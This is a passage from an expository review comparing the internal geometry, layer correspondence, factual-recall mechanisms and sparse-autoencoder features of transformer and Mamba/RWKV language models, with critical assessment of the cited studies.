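Word frequency may still matter. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked the input embeddings of Pythia and SmolLM2 through the later part of training and found that the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. They also found that training gradients fall disproportionately along a few directions that already stand out in the activations, which would tend to reinforce those directions. But Pythia and Mamba learned from the same tokens with the same objective, so word frequency alone can't explain why one ended up much more concentrated than the other.

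### Token similarity from layer to layer

Over-smoothing is a problem in which the tokens of a single text become more alike as they pass through a model's layers. To study it, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured the average cosine similarity between tokens in texts of 2,000 tokens. In the transformers GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, similarity stayed around 0.9 and 0.7, respectively, through most layers, then fell to about 0.3 near the output. In Mamba-2.8B, by contrast, it was only about 0.1 until layer 40 of 64, then rose to 0.7. In Mamba2-2.7B, it stayed at about 0.3 through most layers.

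Hoang and colleagues repeated the measurement on models with random weights. GPT-Neo's token representations were still very similar to one another (roughly 0.75 to 1), but Mamba2's were not (0 to 0.25). They concluded that over-smoothing in transformers comes from the architecture, while in state-space models it comes from training.

Their expanded study covers 21 models and seven datasets and relies more on effective rank, the quantity that RankMe computes. They calculated the rank within each text and divided it by the largest possible value.

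| Family | Highest effective rank at any layer | Share of it left at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Six transformers | 0.476 | 87% |
| Nine recurrent models | 0.493 | 55% |
| Six hybrids | 0.495 | 56% |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a higher RankMe in state-space models. This seems to contradict the near-tie in the first column, but the two studies agree on the models they compared most closely. On news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, Mamba-1.4B peaked at 0.611 and Pythia-1.4B at 0.535. But Mamba2-1.3B reached only 0.544, and the transformer Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.652. Mamba does have a higher effective rank than Pythia, but this advantage does not extend to recurrent models in general.

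The averages in the second column also hide large differences between models. Mamba and Mamba-2 models kept 30 to 36% of their peak rank at the output, while DeltaNet kept 93% and Gated DeltaNet 92%, about the same as Pythia. All of these recurrent models have a fixed-size state, so this cannot alone explain why Mamba's final vectors collapse into fewer directions.

On news articles from another dataset, AG News, transformers with random weight matrices had an average effective rank of 0.235 at the output, compared with 0.630 for recurrent models with random weight matrices. The trained transformers averaged 0.400 and the trained recurrent models 0.271, so the gap was smaller after training and transformers had the higher rank. Some models didn't follow this pattern, such as Qwen2.5-32B, whose rank was higher with random weights than with trained ones under one of the three schemes. The random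 models also differed in whether they kept their trained token embeddings, but when Hoang and colleagues treated the embeddings of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B identically, the randomized Mamba still had the higher rank. Architecture evidently gives the two families very different starting points, but their final geometry depends heavily on training.

The expanded study also supports part of the Jamba2 result. In two other hybrids, Zamba2 and Qwen3.5, layers with attention reduced effective rank more than purely recurrent layers did on a key-value retrieval task when the measure used squared singular values, which give more weight to the leading directions. They did not reduce it detectably more under the standard measure, RankMe. The two measures can disagree because a layer can concentrate variance in a few directions while the rest of the cloud stays broad, as in the example with 101 directions.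 Attention seems to concentrate variance in several hybrids, but the drop in RankMe may be particular to Jamba2.

### What the dominant direction costs

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested in three ways whether a transformer has less room for information when one direction holds much of the variance in its vectors.

One comparison of Pythia and Mamba used small autoencoders to compress the vectors at each layer to r numbers and then reconstruct them. It replaced one token's vector with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The predictions of both models changed by similar amounts at similar depths. The correlation between their layer-by-layer KL curves was 0.86 at r = 64 and 0.91 at r = 512, with a low of 0.85 at an intermediate value of r.

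A dominant direction need not take up much capacity, because a bottleneck of 64 can use one number for it and the other 63 for everything else. But the two models match less closely than the correlations suggest, because correlation ignores differences in level. If one curve were always twice as high as the other, the correlation would still be 1. A stricter coefficient that also penalizes such differences gave 0.64 at a bottleneck of 64 and 0.83 at 512. The models therefore agreed least when the bottleneck was tightest, which is where a difference in capacity should matter most. All these figures also exclude Mamba's last layer, where compression did far more damage than in Pythia's. This damage may be related to the large drop in the effective rank of Mamba's vectors near the output, but neither study tested this.

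The second test used LAMA, a dataset of facts paired with sentences from Wikipedia. In "Historical records of Western culture in Europe begin with Ancient Greece and Ancient Rome", the relation is *continent* and the object is "Europe". Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the vector at the last token of the object and trained linear probes to identify the object. To limit how many directions a probe could use, they built its weight matrix as a product AB, where A reduces the vector to r numbers. At equal r, the probes were about equally accurate on both architectures. This test is rather easy because the vector at "Europe" starts out as the embedding of "Europe", so a probe can do well by recognizing the word, whether or not the model has computed anything about the fact.

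Finally, they retrained the probes after either removing the top principal components for each relation or keeping only those components. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both families. PC1 therefore does not seem to carry a disproportionate share of this information in transformers, despite its large variance.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz acknowledge that their probes and similarity scores are correlational. The autoencoder test goes a little further because it changes a vector and measures the effect on the output. But it only indicates how many numbers each model needs, and two models could need the same number but use them for different things.

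### Agreement within a relation and among neighbours

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz calculated whitened CKA between Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, both on about 10,000 tokens of FineWeb-Edu and on each LAMA relation separately. The scores were substantially higher within relations than on FineWeb-Edu. The gap remained without whitening, when the average score for a layer and its closest match in the other model was 0.78 within relations and 0.52 on FineWeb-Edu.

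Sample size could account for some of the whitened gap. Both models' vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so with 10,000 tokens the whitened score would be about 0.20 by chance. In a relation with only 1,000 sentences, vectors with 500 effective dimensions would score about 0.50 by chance. Chance inflates the unwhitened scores much less, because Pythia has few effective dimensions, but a single dominant direction can distort them. The gap is probably real, because it appears under both methods and they have different weaknesses.

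This result may have a mundane explanation. Many sentences in a relation share an object, and all the vectors come from the object's last token. Two models would score well if they merely placed every "Europe" vector in one group and every "Asia" vector in another. Untrained models would do some of this too, so an untrained baseline is especially important here.

The evidence from neighbour overlap doesn't depend on LAMA, since Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 10,000 tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They found each token's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Overlap between Pythia and Mamba was high at similar relative depths, compared with the 0.001 expected by chance. The neighbourhoods changed considerably from the lower layers to the upper ones, in parallel across the two models. Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B showed the same pattern. The standard error across five batches of 2,000 tokens was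 at most about 0.011.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe both results as local convergence, but they are local in different senses. Sentences that express the same relation share a subject but can lie far apart in a model's space, whereas neighbour overlap concerns the closest tokens in a mixed text. The overlap result resembles Gröger and colleagues' finding that neighbours matched more reliably than distances between vision and language models. The overlap result lacks a seed baseline because there are no public Pythia reruns with different seeds at 1.4 billion parameters.

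### When the similarity appears

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used published checkpoints from throughout Pythia's training to track when these properties developed. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, Pythia was already about as similar to the fully trained Mamba as to its own final version, in both CKA and neighbour overlap. Its IsoScore and PC1 share stabilised only after about 25% of training. Its RankMe rose and then fell.

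They conclude that local structure forms early and global geometry late. Their results suggest a slightly different division, because CKA on the general text, which compares every token with every other, also levelled off within the first 4%. The arrangement of tokens, measured after whitening had equalized the variances, settled early, but the variances themselves settled late, and a whitened score doesn't measure them.

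The dates also cover only the transformers, because no intermediate checkpoints were available for the Mamba models. Mamba may have reached its even spread of variance early, late or gradually. Recurrent models with random weights already use many more directions at the output than transformers with random weights do, so some of that spread could be there before training.

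## Which layers correspond

Neighbour overlap between Pythia and Mamba is high for layers at similar relative depths, which suggests that the two models build their representations in the same order. A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.5. To test whether the order is the same, researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and find the best match for each. If the layers correspond, deeper layers in the first model have steadily deeper best matches in the second.

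Mamba has twice as many layers as a Pythia model of similar size because it combines the token mixer and the MLP in one block, so matching layers by number would be misleading. Every second Mamba layer falls between two Pythia layers and has no exact counterpart. RWKV doesn't have this problem because each of its layers has one part that mixes tokens and another that processes each position separately, as in a transformer.

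### Matching by relative depth

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find individual features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m. For each Pythia feature, they searched all 24 Mamba layers for the feature whose activity correlated best with that of the Pythia feature. The match for a feature in Pythia layer l was most often near Mamba layer 2l, which is at the same relative depth. They found largely the same pattern with a small RWKV-4 model in place of Mamba.

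Searching in the other direction gave slightly different matches. Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two, and its first seven mostly matched Pythia's first three. Exact scaling would give four and six Mamba layers, so Mamba is about one layer behind in the early layers. Wang and colleagues think this is because simple features, such as those that respond to a single token, dominate a larger share of Mamba's layers.

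The broadest study of depth matching includes only one state-space model. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 23 transformers and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has 64 layers. They ran each model on 2,048 web texts and took each layer's vector at the last token of each text. For every pair of layers, they then measured how much each text's ten nearest neighbours overlapped. In all pairs of models, the best-matching layers were at about the same proportional depth.

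The correspondence between layers is not trivial, because a text's nearest neighbours can change with depth in a similar way in both models. In one example, an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest texts, many of which ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model had ten different neighbours, six of which it shared with layer 40 of the Gemma model.

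Wolfram and Schein also tested whether overlap was higher inside a band around the diagonal of the layer-by-layer table than outside it. It was significantly higher for every pair of models, including the 23 pairs with Falcon Mamba. But the band widens as the difference in layer count grows. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, layer j of the shallower model counts as matching layers j to j + n − m of the deeper one. Mistral-7B has 32 layers and Falcon Mamba has 64, so each Mistral-7B layer counts as matching 33 Falcon Mamba layers. The band for this pair covers just over half of the table, so a significant result gives little information about which layers match.

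The comparison with Falcon-11B is much stricter because each of that model's 60 layers can match only five of Falcon Mamba's. Its significant result is therefore better evidence that depth matching extends to state-space models. It also suggests that relative depth matters more than the amount of computation, since here one transformer layer lines up with about one Mamba layer instead of two.

When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters, models still agreed on many neighbours, but the best-matching layers were no longer at corresponding depths. Both early and late layers grouped the strings by their last few characters. The shared order of layers therefore seems to come from how the models process language, not only from a layer's position in the stack.

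Relative depth is also only an approximate guide to which layers correspond. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, but their early layers correspond almost one to one, while Llama's middle layers correspond to far fewer layers in Mistral. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size have to parse their input, and that the more abstract work in the middle layers is easier to compress. If a Mamba and a transformer differ greatly in size, their layers could therefore fail to match by relative depth because of size rather than architecture.

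Another approach is to plot a property of each layer against relative depth and compare the curves. Skean, Arefin and colleagues did this in *Layer by Layer* (2025) for Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. They used each layer's output to represent texts in 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In all three models, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

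The entropy curves were less alike. Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the tokens of a text spread over the available directions, and found a marked dip halfway through Pythia's layers but a flatter curve in Mamba. The difference may be modest, since their figure caption groups Mamba with Pythia as a model whose middle layers change a lot. These curves are weaker evidence of correspondence than neighbour overlap, because the middle layers of two models can both be the most useful without having similar vectors.

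### What each layer adds

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, much of the vector after layer 10 comes from layers 1 to 9. Two layers may therefore look similar even if they add quite different things. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, examined the additions themselves in five transformers and two Mamba models, and split the result of each layer into two parts:

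hₗ₊₁ = T(hₗ) + r(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector at one token position after layer l, T(hₗ) is the prediction of that token's vector after the next layer from hₗ alone, and r(hₗ) is the remainder. To estimate T for a token, Yoo took the 64 tokens with the most similar vectors and fitted a linear map from their vectors at one layer to their vectors at the next.

In both transformers and Mamba models, the predicted change, T(hₗ) − hₗ, pointed in almost the same direction as the actual change, hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, with a cosine similarity that Yoo describes as close to 1. The remainder of the actual change often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted change.

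Yoo then replaced the real vector with the predicted one, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between the size of the prediction error and the change in output.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.906 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.883 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.865 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.837 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.804 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.605 |
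| DistilGPT2 | 0.321 |

Yoo summarizes these correlations as often above 0.7 and reaching about 0.95 in larger models. The highest average is 0.906, in the smallest Pythia model, so the 0.95 presumably comes from individual layers. The Pythia models show no clear trend with size, and the two Mamba models differ from each other more than the larger one differs from Pythia.

Yoo concludes that the remainder contains a disproportionate share of the computation that affects the output. The correlations support this only weakly, because larger errors of any kind should disturb the output more. A comparison with random errors of the same size would be more informative. The correlation was also only 0.06 among the cases where the linear prediction had the largest errors, though it was 0.53 when Yoo used a small nonlinear network for the prediction instead.

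The remainder also differs from what attention or recurrence brings in from other tokens, as Yoo acknowledges. The vector hₗ already contains context gathered by lower layers, so T can predict part of what the next token mixer will add. T is also very flexible, since a linear map of rank 64 in a 768-dimensional space can fit 64 points exactly. This makes the prediction a kind of interpolation between similar tokens. The high cosine similarity may mean little more than that tokens with similar vectors change in similar ways.

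Even so, the split shows how linear CKA could mislead by being sensitive mainly to large directions. If the predicted and actual changes have a cosine similarity of 0.99, about 98% of the squared length of the actual change lies along the predicted direction and 2% outside it. A difference confined to that 2% would hardly affect linear CKA, so two layers could score almost perfectly while differing in a small component that matters for the prediction. Whitening would give that component more weight if it lay in separate directions. Yoo did not compare the remainders of a transformer and a Mamba at matching depths, which would test this directly.

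### Joining two frozen models

Another way to test whether two models' layers correspond is to stitch the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, tried this with a recurrent model and a transformer, without changing the weights of either. They deliberately chose an easy pair, RWKV-4-Raven-7B and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, use the same tokenizer, and were trained on the Pile before being tuned to follow instructions.

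The raw residual streams showed almost no correspondence by depth. Linear CKA averaged 0.05 between layers with the same number and 0.03 between all other pairs. Only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers were most similar to the Pythia layer with the same number, while 26 were most similar to Pythia's first or last layer.

This seems to contradict the depth-matching studies, but the conflict may come from the similarity measure. Kotama and colleagues did not whiten the vectors, so a few high-variance directions could have dominated the result. Measuring neighbour overlap on the same two models would help settle the question.

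They then trained an adapter, a small network that encodes the vectors of both models into a shared space and decodes them. Training penalized errors in reconstructing each model's own vectors and distance between the two models' encodings of the same token at the same layer. On new text from the same source, the two models' encodings had a correlation of 0.901, which fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the tokens of one model. Translation through the shared space recovered 56% of the variance of Pythia's vectors from RWKV's, and 59% in the other direction. Encoding and decoding a model's own vectors recovered only about 70%, which means that much of the loss in translation was not due to the difference between architectures.

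A joined model runs the first few layers of one parent, translates the vector at each position once, and then runs the remaining layers of the other parent. The table shows its accuracy on ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Layers before the switch | RWKV first, then Pythia (ARC-Easy / SciQ) | Pythia first, then RWKV (ARC-Easy / SciQ) |
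|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6% / 70.9% | 62.2% / 69.2% |
| 9 | 59.0% / 67.7% | 57.3% / 64.6% |
| 17 | 48.6% / 54.5% | 57.5% / 68.0% |
| 25 | 47.0% / 51.1% | 59.6% / 69.9% |

RWKV alone scored 61.8% and 67.0%, and Pythia alone scored 65.3% and 81.0%. No joined model matched Pythia, but several came close to RWKV.

To measure how much RWKV contributed, Kotama and colleagues also cut Pythia off at each switch point and sent its vectors straight to its output layer. After five layers, this truncated Pythia scored only 26.8% and 30.5%, so RWKV's 27 layers contributed nearly all of the joined model's performance. After 17 layers, the joined model still beat the truncated one by 17 to 18 percentage points. By layer 25, the difference was no longer significant, so the good scores in the last row are not evidence that RWKV's final layers can use Pythia's vectors.

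Switching late from RWKV to Pythia worked much worse, but this too may be largely due to the adapter. When Kotama and colleagues passed RWKV's vectors through the adapter after 25 layers and then back into RWKV, accuracy fell to 52.2% and 57.9%. The adapter evidently loses information that RWKV's upper layers need.

Joining failed more clearly on Wikipedia text. With five Pythia layers followed by RWKV, perplexity was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone and 16.2 for Pythia alone. In the opposite order, it was 93.9. The adapter had been trained only on instructions and responses. A linear map with a constant term, fitted to Wikipedia text, reduced the perplexity of 45.0 to 21.7, so a better adapter might close part of the gap.

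These results show that RWKV can use translated vectors from Pythia, and the other way round, at least on text like the adapter's training data. Every join linked layers with the same number, so the results do not show whether layers at equal depth have a special relationship. Joining layer 8 of one model to layer 16 of the other would test that. Equal depth may offer little advantage, since linear maps fitted between the raw vectors explained 87% of the variance for layers with the same number and 84% for other pairs. Both figures are inflated because the maps were fitted and tested on the same tokens. Successful stitching can also be a poor guide to shared content. Kotama and colleagues note that other researchers have stitched together a network for images and one for recordings of birdsong.

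### Where stored facts come in

Corresponding layers may not do the same job, and factual recall is a useful test of whether they do. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a model needs information stored in its weights during training. Earlier studies of GPT-style transformers found that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve this information at the last token of the subject ("Tower"). Attention in later layers then moves it to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

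Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to look for the same stages in Mamba-2.8b and compared it with Pythia-2.8b. For example, they ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject. They then copied one vector from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" this restored.

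Across 400 facts, the vectors that mattered in Mamba were in much the same places as in transformers. Vectors at the last token of the subject had a strong effect up to about layer 46 of 64. Vectors at the last token of the prompt had little effect before that layer, but after it, copying a single one restored almost all of the lost probability. This shift from the subject to the end of the prompt was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

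The components responsible within each layer were less alike. In transformers, MLP outputs have a strong effect at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, and attention outputs show the opposite pattern. The output of Mamba's recurrence behaved like attention, with strong effects only at the end, but Sharma and colleagues found no component that behaved like the MLP. The matrix that produces the block's final output was important at both positions, so Mamba seems to go through similar stages without dividing them among separate components.

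They also edited facts by making a small change to a single weight matrix, so that the vector for a particular subject led to a different answer. This worked in a range of early and middle layers for each of Mamba's three main projection matrices, but worked less well after about layer 43 for two of them. The range fits the patching results, but it doesn't independently prove where Mamba stores the facts. Earlier work on transformers found that the layers where patching has the strongest effect are not always the best to edit.

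Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, examined in more detail how information reaches the end of the prompt. They set the weights between chosen pairs of tokens to zero in the attention matrices implicit in Mamba's recurrence, nine consecutive layers at a time. If the probability of the correct answer dropped, the model had been using the connection between those tokens. They tested Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models knew.

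| Source of the blocked information | GPT-2 | Mamba models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Matters most in the layers somewhat past the middle | The same |
| Relation, such as "is owned by" | Matters most in the earliest layers | Matters only in later layers |
| First token of the prompt | Matters | No comparable effect |

The transformers Llama 3 and Mistral followed the GPT-2 pattern. Information about the subject therefore reaches the end of the prompt at roughly the same relative depth in Mamba and the transformers, but they use the relation at different depths. A Mamba layer and a transformer layer at the same relative depth can thus do partly different jobs.

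The size of that difference is uncertain. The knockout acts on the recurrence but leaves the short convolution in place, and the convolution can carry information from the last token of the subject into the first few tokens of the relation, so some of Mamba's apparent dependence on the relation could be dependence on the subject. Nine layers are 37.5% of Mamba-130m but only 14% of a Mamba with 64 layers, so the method locates each stage only roughly, especially in small models.

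The final-layer results are particularly hard to interpret. In Mamba and Falcon Mamba, preventing the last token from using its own input to the recurrence raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. Endy and colleagues do not explain why. Blocking the relation in the last layers also raised the probability after an initial drop, so part of the contrast with GPT-2 could reflect an odd response to the intervention.

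Their last experiment identified which parts of Mamba's state carry the subject forward. They ranked the channels in each layer by how slowly their contents decay. Blocking the slowest-decaying third had much the same effect as blocking all the channels, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. Attention has no counterpart to this division, because the entries in a KV cache do not decay.

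## Whether the two families learn matching features

Layers at the same relative depth can group tokens in similar ways even if the two models divide the information differently. A finer comparison is to check whether individual features in one model have a match in the other, such as whether Mamba also has a feature that is active on the phrase "more or less" if Pythia has one.

A neuron, a single number inside an MLP, would be the simplest unit to compare, but Mamba has no MLP. Its closest equivalent to neurons is the outputs of the nonlinear function in each block. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many of them.

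Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba. On average, a Pythia neuron's best match in Mamba had a correlation of 0.291, and fewer than 15% of neurons had a match above 0.4. The random baseline in the final version of their paper is only 0.078, so the first version went too far in describing this as almost no similarity. Neurons are a poor unit of comparison even within one architecture. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in transformers trained from different seeds.

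### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the problem by working on the residual stream, which both models have. It rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector wᵢ detects feature i, the number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and dᵢ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty pushes most activations to zero.

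Wang and colleagues trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M and the 24 layers of Mamba-130m, each with 24,576 features. They then ran both models on a million tokens of SlimPajama, a large text collection, and recorded every activation. The score for Pythia feature i is its highest correlation with any Mamba feature:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(fᵢ, gⱼ)

Here gⱼ runs over the features of all 24 Mamba SAEs, which makes 589,824 candidates. Two features have a correlation of 1 if their activations rise and fall in proportion across the million tokens.

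They repeated the search in a second Pythia-160M trained with a different random seed, which gives the seed baseline. They also repeated it in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia, because SAE training is partly random too. The table gives the average scores.

| Test | Mamba | Second Pythia | Second SAEs, same Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (SlimPajama) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
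| Web text (OpenWebText) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep only the k largest activations | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The scores of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 were the main results of the first version, from October 2024. The final version moved the main test to SlimPajama, where the gap between Mamba and the second Pythia is about twice as large. In the final version, more than 25% of Pythia's features had a Mamba match above 0.95, compared with more than 30% in the first.

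Wang and colleagues also tested a small RWKV-4 model, and the scores depended heavily on the direction of the search.

| Features from | Best match in Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Best match in RWKV-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | – | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV-4 | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

Mamba's features matched the transformer's slightly better than they matched those of RWKV, the other recurrent model, so these scores give no clear sign of features that recurrent models share and transformers lack. Wang and colleagues suspect that the RWKV scores are low partly because of SAE training, and they do not claim that Mamba resembles a transformer more than RWKV does.

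### What the small gap supports

In the main test, SAE training alone lowers the average score from 1 to 0.806. Retraining the language model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. So on average, a Pythia feature's match in Mamba is nearly as good as its match in another Pythia model.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, and so twice as many candidates. Extra candidates can only raise the maximum, so the gap might be larger with equal numbers of candidates. But Pythia-160M also predicts text much worse than Mamba-130m, which could account for part of the gap. The larger models are closer in quality and still had a gap of 0.055, though the second Pythia in that comparison was an earlier version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which may differ in more than its seed.

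Taking the best of 589,824 candidates also inflates every score. If each feature were active on ten of the million tokens, always at the same strength, about 59 candidates would share one token with a given Pythia feature by chance, and one shared token would give a correlation of about 0.1. To measure the inflation, Wang and colleagues replaced Mamba's SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity. The average best match fell below 0.2, so selection explains only a small part of the 0.681.

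Simple features are a more serious problem. Most pairs with a correlation near 1 are active on one particular token, such as a punctuation mark. Since every "(" enters the residual stream as the same vector, an SAE might find a nearly perfect match for Pythia's "(" feature even in an untrained Mamba. The random baseline does not test this, because it randomizes the SAE but not the language model.

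Simple features should match equally well in Mamba and in a second Pythia, so including them makes the average gap between the two look smaller. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match scores for Mamba and the second Pythia differed by less than 0.05. If those differences average out to zero, the remaining features score at least 0.11 lower on average in Mamba than in the second Pythia.

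However, a feature can score low even when the other model has a similar one. One Pythia feature responds to kinds of intellectual works, and its best match in Mamba responds to long words related to books, videos and events. The theme is similar, but the correlation is only about 0.36 because the two features are strongest on different examples. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, the more complex ones had lower scores, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. The ratings are rough, explaining only 29% of the variance in human experts' ratings of 64 features. Because complex features scored lower in both models, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture. Features that scored below about 0.2 mostly had no discernible meaning.

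The method allows several Pythia features to share one match in Mamba. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the SAEs of neighbouring layers can learn the same feature. More than 73,000 features (25%) scored above 0.95, but they probably represent far fewer distinct properties. In the reverse search, Mamba's features had an average best match of 0.74 in Pythia, which rules out the extreme case in which a few Mamba features match everything in Pythia and the rest match nothing. A search that allowed each feature only one partner would be a stricter test.

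Finally, SAEs miss some of what a model represents. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for four transformers of about a billion parameters, and the reconstructions left 13 to 19% of the variance unexplained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rare features their SAEs missed could differ between architectures. This leaves a gap in the evidence, since a feature that only one architecture needs might well be rare.

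### The 99.98% figure

Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report a much more striking result, that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a feature as active wherever its activation was above zero, and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity:

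J = (tokens on which both features are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

One study compared each of 12,288 Mamba features with 32,768 Pythia features and kept the best match. The best-match scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. The study labelled a Mamba feature "aligned" if its score was above 0.35, and 12,285 features met that threshold.

Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the range of scores, so it has no independent basis, and they call their categories descriptive. With a threshold of 0.42, the aligned share would have been zero. Even for the best-matched pair of features in the study, 59% of the tokens that activated either feature activated only one. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two models have "virtually identical latent geometries".

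The scores may be no higher than chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a share p of the tokens, their expected Jaccard similarity is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens and 0.35 for features active on 52%. Almost all the scores fall between 0.35 and 0.412, while those of Wang and colleagues ranged from below 0.2 to nearly 1. That is suspicious, even though a score of 0.35 would normally be impressive because features from a well-trained SAE are active on few tokens.

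One possible explanation is that the Mamba SAE was not sparse. If a Mamba feature is active on every token, its Jaccard similarity with any Pythia feature is the share of tokens on which the Pythia feature is active. All such Mamba features would then have the same best match and the same score. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report a random baseline or the share of tokens on which features are active, so the 99.98% figure cannot be used as evidence that the features match.

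Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the three features that fell below the threshold. One was active on timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a timestamp. They hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting. They acknowledge that the cause could instead be the Mamba dictionary, which was less than half the size of Pythia's and might combine them for that reason alone.

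### One dictionary for several models

Even two SAEs trained on the same model disagree to some extent, which limits any method that matches features afterwards. Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share a single list of features. The encoder of one model turns its activations into a sparse code z, and every model j then has to reconstruct its own activations from that code:

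x̂⁽ʲ⁾ = D⁽ʲ⁾z

Feature 500 has a separate direction in each model, but training pushes it to be active on the same inputs in every model.

Ognev and colleagues built such a dictionary for four transformers from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The models use different tokenizers, so the researchers compared activations at points where all four had read the same text. In half of the training steps, the four models' activations jointly determined which features to use for a token, and in the other half, one model's activations determined the features for all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs for each model.

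They then froze the dictionary and added Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid that uses linear attention in three of every four blocks. They trained only the new model's encoder and decoder.

| | Qwen3.5-2B | Transformers added the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, relative to the model's own SAE | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Typical correlation of a feature's activations across models | 0.784 | 0.785 |

The second column averages four runs in which Ognev and colleagues left out one of the original transformers and added it later. The hybrid fitted the dictionary almost as well as these transformers did, so replacing most of the attention had little visible effect on the fit.

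This is good evidence that a hybrid's residual stream contains the information needed to compute the same features, but weaker evidence that the hybrid developed those features by itself. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that joint training rewards agreement between the original models, but argue that this objection does not apply to models added later. But the original models' feature selections guided the new encoder's training, which may account for some of the hybrid's agreement. The encoder could also, like a probe, construct a feature from information that the hybrid stores in another form. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier shared dictionaries align only the numbering of concepts, while each model keeps its own version of them.

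The hybrid is also a weak test of the effect of architecture. A quarter of its blocks do not use linear attention, and its developer made one of the four original models, so the two may have been trained on similar text. A dictionary trained on Pythia and Mamba would better separate the effects of architecture and training data, since both models were trained on the Pile and neither mixes the two designs.

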